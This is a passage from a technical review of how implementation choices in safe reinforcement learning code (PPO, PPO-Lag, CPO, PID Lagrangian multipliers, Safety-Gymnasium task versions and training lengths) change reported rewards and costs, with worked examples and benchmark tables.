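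Engstrom and colleagues also tested PPO without clipping but with the other additions. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, higher on every task than PPO with clipping alone. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, however, PPO without clipping scored −0.39, worse than a random policy. The negative score was due to one of the seven tasks, HalfCheetah, which Engstrom and colleagues did not test. They also searched for the best combination of additions for the version without clipping, but used the fixed set from Baselines for standard PPO. They ran the same search for TRPO with additions, which also used a schedule for its limit on KL divergence. Some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come from this extra tuning.

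The additions also changed how much the policy shifted between updates. The KL divergence between successive policies tended to grow during training in PPO without the additions, but with them it rose until about halfway and then fell. Neither version kept the probability ratios within the clipping range. In safe reinforcement learning, CPO and TRPO-Lag build on TRPO while PPO-Lag builds on PPO, so a comparison between them partly measures the effect of the additions unless their code shares the same ones.

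### More than 50 choices

Andrychowicz and colleagues carried out the largest study of individual implementation choices. They wrote one program with more than 50 options and first checked that it performed about as well as the published PPO when given Baselines' settings. They then trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Because many choices interact, they varied related choices together, drawing random combinations within each group and training every combination with three seeds. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what a researcher could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

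| Choice | Effect on reward |
|---|---|
| Observation normalisation | crucial on every robot except Hopper |
| Normalising the value network's targets | crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, harmful on Walker2d |
| Advantage normalisation | little effect |
| Value-loss clipping | harmful at every threshold tested |
| Gradient clipping | small gain |
| Small initial weights in the policy's last layer | 66% gain on Humanoid |
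| Learning-rate decay to zero | 15% gain on Ant, very small gains on three others |
| Squashing actions into range with a smooth function instead of cutting them off | 30% gain on HalfCheetah, slight gain overall |

The size of the initialisation effect surprised the team, because papers rarely mention that choice. They did not test early stopping. The closest options they tested were penalties and limits on KL divergence, which helped only on HalfCheetah. They suspect that clipping already limits how much the policy changes in each update.

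The result for Walker2d differs from that of Engstrom and colleagues, who found that a related kind of normalisation helped on that robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that normalisation may interact with value-loss clipping, which they had switched off in this experiment. If so, combining choices that each work well individually may not produce a good program.

The importance of a choice also depends on the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the treatment of time limits the most consequential detail. A program should keep estimating future reward when a time limit ends an episode, as OmniSafe's adapter does. Andrychowicz and colleagues found no visible effect from getting this wrong, probably because their episodes could last 1,000 steps and few steps were near the limit. The survey also cites a catalogue by Huang and colleagues of 37 details needed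 to reproduce PPO on Atari video games, and claims that omitting any of them materially changes the results. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that some choices made almost no difference for simulated robots, so their results do not support such a strong claim for those tasks.

The study's scores average reward over the whole of training, so a choice that slows learning but leads to a better final policy could score poorly.

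### Five versions of PPO on 56 games

By 2020, researchers had good evidence that implementation details matter, but many still treated implementations of the same algorithm as equivalent. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that did so. Some used a substitute for the original implementation. Others switched implementations between experiments, including one that used different implementations of SAC for its single-agent and multi-agent results. The search looked for papers that mention at least two popular libraries, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

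To test the assumption, Hundal and colleagues used differential testing, an established method for finding software faults. The tester gives two programs the same input and compares the outputs. If they differ, at least one program is behaving unexpectedly, even if nobody knows the correct output. This suits reinforcement learning, where no one can say in advance how much reward a correct PPO implementation should earn. The method normally assumes that a program gives the same output every time, so they treated the hyperparameters as the input and the distribution of results over repeated runs as the output, with statistical intervals to allow for chance.

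A small initial trial compared five implementations of DQN, an older algorithm, on three Atari games. With the same hyperparameters, the implementations learned at visibly different rates. One suspected cause was exploration. DQN takes random actions at first and gradually takes fewer of them. Stable Baselines3 started this reduction immediately, while Google's Dopamine library started it much later.

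The main experiment compared the PPO implementations in Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. Each ran five times on each of 56 Atari games, for 1,400 runs in total. The team averaged the reward over the last 100 episodes of each run and rescaled it so that random play scores 0 and a professional human tester scores 1. They called a run superhuman if it scored above 1.

Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL achieved superhuman performance in 50% of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. None of the first three was reliably better than another over the 56 games as a whole, but their average rewards differed significantly in nine of the games.

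| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, frame limit matched | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | yes |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | no |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | yes |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | no |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | no |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | no |
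| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | yes |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | no |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | no |

Hundal and colleagues read the source code to find the causes, removed each discrepancy they found, and ran the programs again. The strong implementations differed in how they clipped gradients, but the gaps remained when the researchers switched clipping off everywhere. Baselines also averaged gradients over several processes, and switching that off did not help either.

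The third discrepancy was the maximum episode length. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL used a version of the game library that stops an episode after 108,000 frames, while Baselines used an older version that allows longer episodes. Setting the same limit in Baselines removed the differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. The only confirmed cause was therefore a default in the environment software, which a reader could miss even after checking every line of the PPO update.

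The other six games remain unexplained. In Gopher, Krull, Robotank and Zaxxon, Stable Baselines3 is the outlier, so an oddity in Baselines cannot explain every difference. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested two other possible causes, the treatment of time limits and value-loss clipping, but nobody has confirmed either by rerunning the games. Chance may also account for some of the six. Hundal and colleagues counted a game as different if its p-value was below 0.05, so about three of 56 games would be counted as different even if the programs were identical. The gap in Chopper Command, where two programs score about six times as high as the third, is far too large to be due to chance.

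Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor result to a misleading code example in its repository, which Hundal and colleagues had followed. This suggests that the problem was the instructions more than the algorithm, although an ordinary user would probably have followed the same example. RLlib's developers had not responded to the report about PPO, so the cause of that library's low scores is unknown.

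Hundal and colleagues recommend that library developers run such comparisons automatically whenever they change their code. Testing whole training runs catches faults anywhere in the program, but the study took about 10,000 GPU hours. Comparing individual functions, such as the one that computes advantages, takes less computation and shows where a fault lies, but it works only if both libraries divide the work into similar functions, and many do not. Hundal and colleagues also warn against testing on only a few games, because testing on a well-known subset of five Atari games would have missed six of the nine differences.

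Atari games have no cost signal, and the agent chooses from a short list of button presses, whereas the Point robot sets the force of two actuators. None of the five libraries specialises in safe reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that well-known versions of PPO can produce different results under the same settings, but it gives no estimate of how much cost would differ between two versions of PPO-Lag.

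### The same questions with different DDPG code

Hundal and colleagues also tested whether changing the implementation can alter a paper's conclusions. They chose a paper by Islam and colleagues that has more than 300 citations and describes its settings carefully. Islam and colleagues had used another research team's code to look for good hyperparameters for DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. On HalfCheetah, they concluded that a large network (layers of 400 and 300 units) clearly beat smaller ones, that unscaled rewards worked much better than rewards multiplied by 0.1, and that a batch size of 128 beat 64 and 32.

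Hundal and colleagues repeated the three experiments with the DDPG in Stable Baselines3, again with five runs per setting. The larger batch was still better, but the large network did no better than one with two layers of 100 units, and no reward scale was better than any other. They argue that someone who follows the original advice with different code may see no benefit, though they do not call the original findings incorrect.

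This evidence is weaker than the PPO comparison. In both cases where the result changed, the replication found no clear difference, which is more likely to happen by chance than a reversal. Hundal and colleagues justify five runs per setting on the grounds that results pooled across the Atari suite are reliable, but here they tested only one robot. The networks may also differ, since Islam and colleagues' text lists two layers of 64 units and the replication used two layers of 100. The replication makes it likely that advice on hyperparameters depends on the implementation, but a stronger test would run both DDPG implementations side by side, with more seeds and more than one robot.

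## How the code that enforces the constraint varies

PPO-Lag inherits every implementation choice in PPO and adds more of its own. The program has to measure the cost, use it to set a multiplier, and apply that multiplier in the policy update. Published equations don't fully specify any of these steps. CPO uses a chain of approximations instead of a slowly adjusting multiplier, and the programmer has to choose their settings too.

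### From a limit to a multiplier

A Lagrangian method folds the cost limit into a single objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\theta}\; J_R(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi_\theta) - d\big)$$

The program adjusts the policy's weights θ to raise this objective and adjusts λ to lower it. The derivative with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a downhill step of size η adds η(J_C − d) to λ. A negative λ would pay the agent for incurring cost, so the rule stops at zero:

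$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives this rule for both PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag.

For the policy update, the program estimates two advantages for each action. A_R is the usual one, and A_C is positive if the action led to more cost than expected. PPO-Lag combines them and puts the result where plain PPO has its single advantage:

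$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

The numerator follows from the objective. The division is a practical addition that makes the weights on reward and cost sum to one, so λ = 1 gives them equal weight and λ = 9 puts 90% of the weight on cost. For any given λ, the division only rescales the whole objective, so it does not change which policy is best. Without it, the training signal grows with λ, and the policy's steps may grow too. Some optimisers rescale gradients, which cancels most of this effect.

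In OmniSafe's PPO-Lag file, the function that computes the advantage divides by 1 + λ, but a comment earlier in the file describes the policy loss without the division. A programmer who reimplemented PPO-Lag from that comment would leave out the division.

### The same rule in two libraries

SafePO's settings come from SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, and OmniSafe's from its source code.

| Choice | SafePO | OmniSafe |
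|---|---|---|
| Starting value of λ | 0.001 | chosen in the settings |
| Learning rate η | 0.035 | chosen in the settings |
| Optimiser for λ | Adam | any PyTorch optimiser, selected by name |
| Division by 1 + λ | yes | yes |
| Cost compared with the limit | total per episode | average total per episode |

The two programs look alike here, but OmniSafe's update depends on the optimiser. A comment in its multiplier code gives the plain rule above, while the code itself passes the gradient to whichever optimiser the user has named, so the comment is accurate only if that optimiser takes plain gradient steps.

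The order of operations also determines which batch the penalty is based on. OmniSafe updates λ first and then trains the policy with the new value. A program that trained the policy first would always apply a penalty based on the previous batch.

The code can differ even between versions of the same library. One build of OmniSafe's documentation shows code that raises any starting value below 0.00001 to 0.00001, while OmniSafe's code in another build uses a minimum of 0. The difference is far too small to matter at a starting value of 0.001, but a reader would not learn of it from any paper.

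### Three updates by hand

Suppose the cost limit is 25, λ starts at 0.001 and η is 0.035. Three batches in a row have average costs of 60, 50 and 40, which exceed the limit by 35, 25 and 15. With plain gradient steps, the first update adds 0.035 × 35 = 1.225 to λ.

Adam instead divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their typical size, so the size of the violation largely cancels out. Its first step is always almost exactly η, here 0.035. The table uses Adam's standard averaging factors, 0.9 and 0.999.

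| Update | Measured cost | λ with plain steps | λ with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.226 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.101 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 40 | 2.626 | 0.103 |

Both programs use the same equation, starting value and learning rate, but after three updates cost has a weight of 72% in the first and 9% in the second. In a real run the measured costs would soon diverge as well, because the first agent would have a much stronger incentive to avoid hazards.

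If the cost stayed above the limit, Adam would need about 75 updates to bring λ to 2.63. At 20,000 steps per update, that is 1.5 million steps of a typical 10-million-step run. The gap widens on tasks with larger costs. For a violation of 350, the first plain step would be 12.25, while Adam's would still be 0.035. A learning rate copied between programs with different optimisers therefore changes λ by a different amount.

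Adam's updates also depend on earlier batches. If the fourth batch has a cost of 20, which is within the limit, plain steps lower λ to 2.45, but Adam raises its λ to 0.13 because its running average still reflects the earlier violations.

A slow multiplier can be a reasonable choice. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) notes that proofs of convergence have relied on updating λ more slowly than the policy, but that many policies may violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. OmniSafe's documentation similarly warns that a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier may lead to low reward, and a small one may lead to violations. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) tests adaptive learning rates instead of constant ones with PPO-Lag and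 a Lagrangian version of DDPG, and reports more stable training on four Bullet-Safety-Gym environments.

### Keeping λ between its bounds

OmniSafe resets λ to zero if the optimiser's step makes it negative, but leaves Adam's running averages unchanged. Suppose a policy has had a cost of 15 for a long time, so λ is zero, and the cost then jumps to 60. Plain steps raise λ to 1.225 immediately. With Adam, the running average stays negative for two more updates, so the agent trains on another 40,000 steps of high cost without any penalty.

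Another way to keep λ positive is to store an unrestricted number x and set λ = log(1 + eˣ), the softplus function. Softplus never reaches zero, but it is almost flat when λ is small. Starting from 0.001, a plain gradient step on x after a violation of 35 would raise λ by about a millionth as much as the rule above. Programs that use softplus therefore need a larger starting value, an optimiser that rescales gradients, or a loss that bypasses the flat part.

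An upper bound on the multiplier λ keeps the penalty from overwhelming the reward. OmniSafe sets no bound unless the user does. A bound that is too low can disable the constraint, and in *Issues about cup*, the user GoodEureka describes a possible case in SafePO. GoodEureka trained CUP, one of the constrained-update methods, on PointGoal1 and found that λ had an upper bound of 0.2. λ reached the bound very quickly, as expected from the settings, since at 0.035 per update it takes about six updates, or 120,000 of the run's 10 million steps.

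CUP improves the reward in a first stage and corrects the cost in a second. In a single-seed run by one user, GoodEureka, a limit on KL divergence usually stopped the second stage after one update, and CUP behaved much like plain PPO. Ji and colleagues reported a cost of 18.15 for SafePO's CUP on the same task, well within the cost limit, so the code or the settings may have changed in between.

### The discounting trap

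The update rule does not define J_C. Stooke and colleagues define it as a discounted sum, as do Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The two libraries use the undiscounted total. OmniSafe reads the mean episode cost from its log, and SafePO uses the total cost of the current episodes.

Take a policy with a steady cost of 0.025 per step. Over 1,000 steps the costs add up to 25, exactly the usual limit. Discounted at 0.99, the same costs come to

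$$0.025 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{1000}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 2.5$$

A program that compared this figure with 25 would treat the policy's cost as a tenth of the limit. It would not register a violation until the robot spent about 250 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards. SafePO's plain PPO, which ignores cost, averaged a cost of 48.20 on PointGoal1. If that cost were spread evenly over the episode, it would be about 4.8 after discounting, so λ would drop to zero and PPO-Lag would turn into PPO. The error might not be visible in the log, because the program would report that every policy met the constraint.

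Spoor and colleagues avoided this problem, regardless of their definition, because they trained with OmniSafe. One of their cost limits is 400, which makes sense only for undiscounted totals, because with a cost of at most 1 per step, a sum discounted at 0.99 can never exceed 100.

These programs still discount costs when they compute A_C. Spoor and colleagues, like SafePO, used a discount factor of 0.99, so a step inside a hazard late in the episode barely affects the advantage of an early action, but it counts in full when the program updates the multiplier λ. The multiplier can therefore keep rising because of costs that the policy update barely connects to the actions that led to them.

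### Reacting to the size and trend of the violation

The plain rule adds up all past violations, a method engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so the penalty peaks just as the violation ends. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ falls until cost crosses the limit again, and the cycle repeats. In a run by Stooke and colleagues, where the Doggo robot had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200, cost and λ rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, also attribute the oscillation to the delay between changes in the policy and changes in λ.

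The mathematics resembles that of a weight on a spring. Writing x for the policy's weights and g(x) for the violation, Stooke and colleagues follow earlier work and combine the updates of x and λ into one equation:

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0$$

The matrix A acts as friction and α, the learning rate for λ, acts as the stiffness of the spring, so raising α stiffens the spring without adding friction. If λ also responds to the current size of the violation, with strength β, the friction becomes A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added term never reduces the friction, so the swings can die down faster.

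The PID Lagrangian method uses this idea. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms in the version that Spoor and colleagues give:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\right)$$

$$\xi_k = J_C^{(k)} - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + \xi_k), \qquad \partial_k = \max\left(0,\, J_C^{(k)} - J_C^{(k-1)}\right)$$

ξ is the current violation, I is the running total of violations, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost has fallen. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the response to each, respectively. When K_P and K_D are zero and K_I equals η, this is the plain rule.

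The gains vary widely between programs. FSRL, another PyTorch library of safe algorithms, sets K_P, K_I and K_D to 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 by default. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, which they describe as the most commonly used configuration in practice. With K_D at zero, the controller has no derivative term, though the method is still called PID.

The FSRL gains produce multipliers of 1.77, 1.28 and 0.79 for the costs of 60, 50 and 40, with I starting at zero. λ falls while cost is still above the limit because the violation is shrinking. The other gains produce multipliers of 0.007, 0.0085 and 0.009 for the same costs. The final weight on cost is 44% with the FSRL gains and 0.9% with the others.

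These figures come from the bare formula, and real programs add steps. Spoor and colleagues started λ at 1, smoothed the measured violation with a moving average, compared each cost with the one from ten updates earlier and capped λ at 100. They also rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, an idea they took from Stooke and colleagues. This makes λ = 1 weight cost and reward equally on every task, whereas without rescaling the same λ can be a strong penalty on one task and a weak one on another, depending on the units of reward and cost. FSRL also has an option called rescaling, which is on by default.

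FSRL's default cost limits also vary. The base class for Lagrangian methods has an infinite limit, which amounts to no constraint, while the CPO agent has a limit of 10. A user who relied on the defaults could end up comparing two algorithms that were solving different problems.

### What happens when λ is held fixed

Spoor and colleagues isolated the effect of the multiplier λ by holding it fixed during training. They trained PPO-Lag in OmniSafe on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using 25 values of λ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. In four of the tasks the Point robot navigates, and in the other four a robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. They ran each setting with ten seeds, for 35 million steps per run, and averaged the results over the last 5% of training.

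Plotting reward against cost for all 25 values gives an estimate of the best reward available at each cost. The curve's shape differs between tasks. In PointCircle1, reward rises quickly up to a cost of about 20 and slowly after that. In PointButton1, it rises fairly steadily throughout. The hopping robot's curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The value of λ that meets a given limit also differs between tasks, so a multiplier tuned on one task is a poor guide to another.

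They then compared the best fixed λ with the gradient and PID rules at two cost limits per task. Together with the first part of the study, these comparisons took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours. Each cell below gives reward, then cost.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Gradient rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
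| PointCircle1 | 10 | 43.42 / 3.91 | 42.43 / 9.61 | 41.30 / 4.10 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 45.16 / 4.75 | 41.80 / 19.94 | 46.10 / 23.37 |
| HopperVelocity | 25 | 1,292 / 6.31 | 1,683 / 24.54 | 1,444 / 26.56 |
| HopperVelocity | 400 | 1,980 / 428.91 | 1,683 / 357.75 | 1,713 / 347.49 |

Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the gradient rule's reward by 71% on PointGoal1 but barely changed it on PointCircle1. The hopping robot earned the same reward under the gradient rule at both of its limits, even though one was 16 times the other.

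The PID rule's cost on PointGoal1 was close to 30 whatever the limit. One would expect this if λ hardly responded to the violation, perhaps because the gains were very small. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of gains and list this as a limitation. Over all 16 combinations of task and limit, the gradient rule did best in seven and the PID rule in six, so the study gives no general reason to prefer either.

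Results with a fixed multiplier λ varied widely across seeds. On the two-legged Walker2d with a cost limit of 400, the average cost was 410 with a standard deviation of 319. On the Ant robot with a limit of 25, the average reward was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so some runs must have failed badly. A fixed λ cannot correct a run that goes wrong, and the method for choosing it was also imprecise. On PointCircle1, the value chosen for a limit of 25 led to a cost of only 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute small deviations of this kind to the smoothing of their curves.

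They recommend testing every Lagrangian method with at least one limit where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter, and suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1. The usual limit of 25 for every task constrains an algorithm heavily on some tasks and very little on others. The evidence comes mainly from PPO in a single library, and their preliminary results with SAC show curves of a different shape.

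### One CPO update

CPO works out a new multiplier at every update instead of carrying one over from the last. It looks for a change x in the policy's weights that solves a simplified problem:

$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \delta$$

Here g and b are the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, and c = J_C − d is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. H describes how quickly the KL divergence from the old policy grows as the weights change, and δ is the largest divergence allowed. The approximations are linear for reward and cost and quadratic for the divergence, and they are accurate only near the current policy.

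The solution requires H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. For PointGoal1, a policy network with two layers of 64 units has about 8,200 weights, so H would have about 67 million entries. Programs avoid building H by using the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the answer by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. They normally stop after a small, fixed number of rounds, well before the answer is exact.

Most programs also add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H, because an H estimated from one batch may be close to zero in some directions. If its value in one direction is 0.01, damping of 0.1 raises it to 0.11 and makes the solution in that direction eleven times smaller. Two programs with the same δ will therefore move the policy in different directions if they use different damping or a different number of rounds.

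CPO next calculates the most that one update can reduce the predicted cost, which is √(2δs), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b. Comparing this figure with c gives four cases, which determine the problem CPO solves.

| Current policy | Within reach of one update | Update |
|---|---|---|
| within the limit | no step would break the limit | improve reward, as TRPO does |
| within the limit | some steps would break it | improve reward without breaking the limit |
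| over the limit | some steps would restore compliance | improve reward among those steps |
| over the limit | no step would restore compliance | reduce cost and ignore reward |

The last row is the infeasible case, where the update is a recovery step. OmniSafe logs the case, so a user can count how often the update could not optimize for reward.

Inconsistent units can cause errors here, much as discounting can for λ. Suppose the cost per episode is above the limit by c = 5, and the largest permitted policy update could lower it by 8. CPO should find an update that brings the cost within the limit. But if the code averages the cost gradient over the 1,000 steps of an episode without also dividing c by 1,000, it will compare 5 with a predicted reduction of only 0.008 and switch to recovery. When the cost is 5 below the limit, the same error makes it look as if no permitted update could break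 the limit, so the code ignores cost. Such a program would alternate between ignoring cost and ignoring reward, and would almost never balance the two.

Even correct code can pick the wrong case by chance. A batch of 20,000 steps contains 20 episodes of PointGoal1. If the cost of individual episodes has a standard deviation of 40, the batch average has a standard error of about 9, so a policy whose true average cost is 20 will often appear to break the limit of 25.

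Because the proposed step rests on approximations, the program then tests it with a line search. It tries the full step, checks the results on the batch, and shortens the step if they are unacceptable. OmniSafe allows 15 attempts and multiplies the step by 0.8 each time, so the last attempt is about 4% of the original length. Programs can differ in these numbers and in what they accept. A program might require reward to improve on every update, or it might drop that requirement during recovery, when the step isn't meant to improve reward. Keeping the requirement during recovery could lead the program to reject every attempt and leave an unsafe policy unchanged.

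OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* lists three sources of error in CPO: the sampled data, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. It introduces FOCOPS, which uses only first-order approximations. According to OmniSafe, this eliminates the last two sources of error, makes the method much simpler to implement, and removes the need for recovery steps.

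In its first Safety Gym experiments, OpenAI found that Lagrangian methods outperformed CPO, contradicting an earlier result. The cause may be CPO's equations, or the approximations and settings in OpenAI's implementation. SafePO's version of CPO came much closer to the cost limit on PointGoal1 than OpenAI's did, so whether Lagrangian methods outperform CPO may depend on which implementation of CPO a researcher runs.

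## How tasks, training length and measurement change the numbers

Two researchers who run identical PPO-Lag code can report different numbers if they use different versions of a task, train for different lengths of time or measure the finished policy differently.

### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues replaced the obsolete mujoco-py with a direct connection to MuJoCo, so Safety-Gymnasium can use newer versions of the physics engine. Their fix for the oscillation of the Point and Car robots could affect cost as well as reward, because an oscillating robot may repeatedly cross the edge of a hazard that a steady one would pass by.

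Ray and colleagues' 2019 scores for Point and Car are therefore not comparable with scores from Safety-Gymnasium, even when the task name and cost limit are the same. Ji and colleagues mention no such adjustment to the four-legged Doggo robot, but its tasks also moved to the new interface, so comparisons with its old scores may also be unreliable. The safest way to compare against OpenAI's algorithms is to rerun them in Safety-Gymnasium.

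### What v0 and v1 mean

Safety-Gymnasium marks each task's version with a suffix on its name. In the velocity tasks, a robot must move as fast as possible, and every step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, release 0.2.0 moved these tasks from v0 to v1. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* lists the speed limits for both versions, given here in metres per second.

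| Robot | Limit in v0 | Limit in v1 | v1 relative to v0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 | 1.98 |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 | 1.02 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 | 0.60 |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 | 1.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 | 1.11 |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 | 4.71 |

A Hopper that moves at a steady 0.6 metres per second for 1,000 steps has a cost of 1,000 in v0 and 0 in v1. A Humanoid that moves at a steady 2 metres per second, also for 1,000 steps, has a cost of 0 in v0 and 1,000 in v1. Results for Ant might still hold if someone confused the two versions, but results for the other robots probably would not. Ji and colleagues' results tables give task names without version suffixes, so a reader has to find the version elsewhere.

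The suffix belongs to a task and not to the whole suite. OmniSafe's results table lists the velocity tasks as v1 and PointGoal1 as v0, although both come from Safety-Gymnasium. The underlying robot tasks have separate version numbers. SafetyHalfCheetahVelocity-v1 builds on the v4 series of Gymnasium, a general suite without costs. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* explains that v2 of the robot task used mujoco-py and v4 uses MuJoCo's own interface.

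Some changes do not lead to a new suffix. Releases 0.1.1 and 0.1.2 of Safety-Gymnasium fixed errors in the compass and camera observations, but their release notes mention no new task version. A researcher therefore needs to record the package version as well as the task name.

### CRAX's tasks and their originals

Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made CRAX's versions of Goal and Push harder than the originals, and they warn that their scores are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results. The easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal has 12 hazards, compared with eight in Safety-Gymnasium's PointGoal1. In CRAX, the cost rises gradually from a hazard's edge to its centre, whereas in PointGoal1 it is 1 anywhere inside the hazard. CRAX's Point robot can also move in any direction without turning first.

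On Point Goal, CRAX's PPO-Lag earned 94% of plain PPO's reward and stayed just within the limit, at 24.9. SafePO's PPO-Lag earned 47% on PointGoal1 and exceeded the limit. The tasks differ in too many ways for these figures to show which implementation is better.

The velocity tasks are easier to match because they consist of a standard robot and a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues chose Ant, which has the same speed limit in CRAX as in SafetyAntVelocity-v1. They trained OmniSafe's PPO-Lag on the original task and their own PPO-Lag on the CRAX version, with a cost limit of 25, ten seeds and two million steps per run. To put the rewards on the same scale, they switched off CRAX's reward scaling and set the episode length to 1,000 steps.

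Both programs reached a reward close to 3,000, with the cost oscillating around 25. CRAX levelled off after about one million steps and OmniSafe after about 1.9 million, and CRAX exceeded the cost limit by less along the way. The rewards started at about −10 in CRAX and −175 in OmniSafe. CRAX squashes each action into the permitted range. OmniSafe draws unrestricted actions, and the task penalizes their size before MuJoCo clips them to that range.

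Tomilin and colleagues reasonably call this comparison a sanity check. It covers one robot and one algorithm for 0.4% of CRAX's usual training length. The simulator and the PPO code both changed, so the comparison can't show which of them made CRAX learn faster. Errors in the two could also partly cancel out. The result makes a serious fault in the CRAX version of Ant Velocity less likely, but it provides no evidence about Goal or Push.

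### One million steps or ten million

OmniSafe's benchmark documentation lists a reward of 3,507 for PPO on SafetyHalfCheetahVelocity-v1 in one table and 6,922 in another. The second table's caption gives a training length of ten million steps. The first table's caption mentions ten evaluation iterations and several seeds, but no training length.

The first figure probably comes from runs of about one million steps. OmniSafe shows training curves for the velocity tasks at only two lengths, one million and ten million steps, and its benchmark script has settings for both. The other robots' results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

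| Robot | PPO, length not stated | PPO, ten million steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 5,978 | 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,922 | 2.0 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 2,337 | 0.9 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 | 9,116 | 8.2 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 120 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 | 6,240 | 1.6 |

If the first column does come from one-million-step runs, most of these robots reach higher rewards with longer training, and Humanoid's reward is much higher. Hopper's reward was slightly lower in the longer runs, but the difference is small compared with the spread of its results.

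Training length can also change which algorithm looks best. In the first table, the natural policy gradient (a predecessor of TRPO) earned 3,839 on Humanoid, TRPO 1,462 and PPO 1,106. After ten million steps the order reversed, with PPO at 9,116, TRPO at 8,681 and the natural policy gradient at 8,055. The later order is less certain because TRPO's standard deviation was 3,934.

The shorter and longer training runs in OmniSafe's script both collect 500 batches, so the longer run uses about ten times as much data for each update. Stopping the longer run after one million steps would not reproduce the shorter one, because it would have completed only 50 batches.

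This matters for safe algorithms because a Lagrangian method usually adjusts the penalty multiplier λ once per batch. With Adam and SafePO's learning rate of 0.035, λ could rise to about 1.75 in 50 updates if the cost stayed above the limit. One million steps with batches of 2,048 would allow about 490 updates, and λ could then reach about 17. If a paper gives only the number of steps, readers can't tell how often the algorithm could adjust the penalty.

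Training length also differs between families of algorithms. The default in OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* is one million steps, with three million as an alternative, while the on-policy default is ten million. Off-policy methods reuse old experience, so even the same number of steps would not mean the same amount of learning. When Tomilin and colleagues compared SAC with PPO, they trained both for 500 million steps and set SAC to use each recorded step 16 times on average.

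Training length also affects how the velocity tasks are defined. Safety-Gymnasium set each speed limit at half the top speed of a trained PPO agent. One build of its *Safe Velocity* documentation gives the agent's training length as one million steps, but another gives ten million. The limits are fixed numbers, so this discrepancy doesn't affect existing results. But someone setting a limit for a new robot by the same method might get a very different value depending on which training length they used.

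### Measuring the trained policy

A policy network for robot control usually outputs the average and spread of a distribution of actions. During training, the program samples actions from this distribution so that the agent explores. During a test, it can keep sampling or always use the average action.

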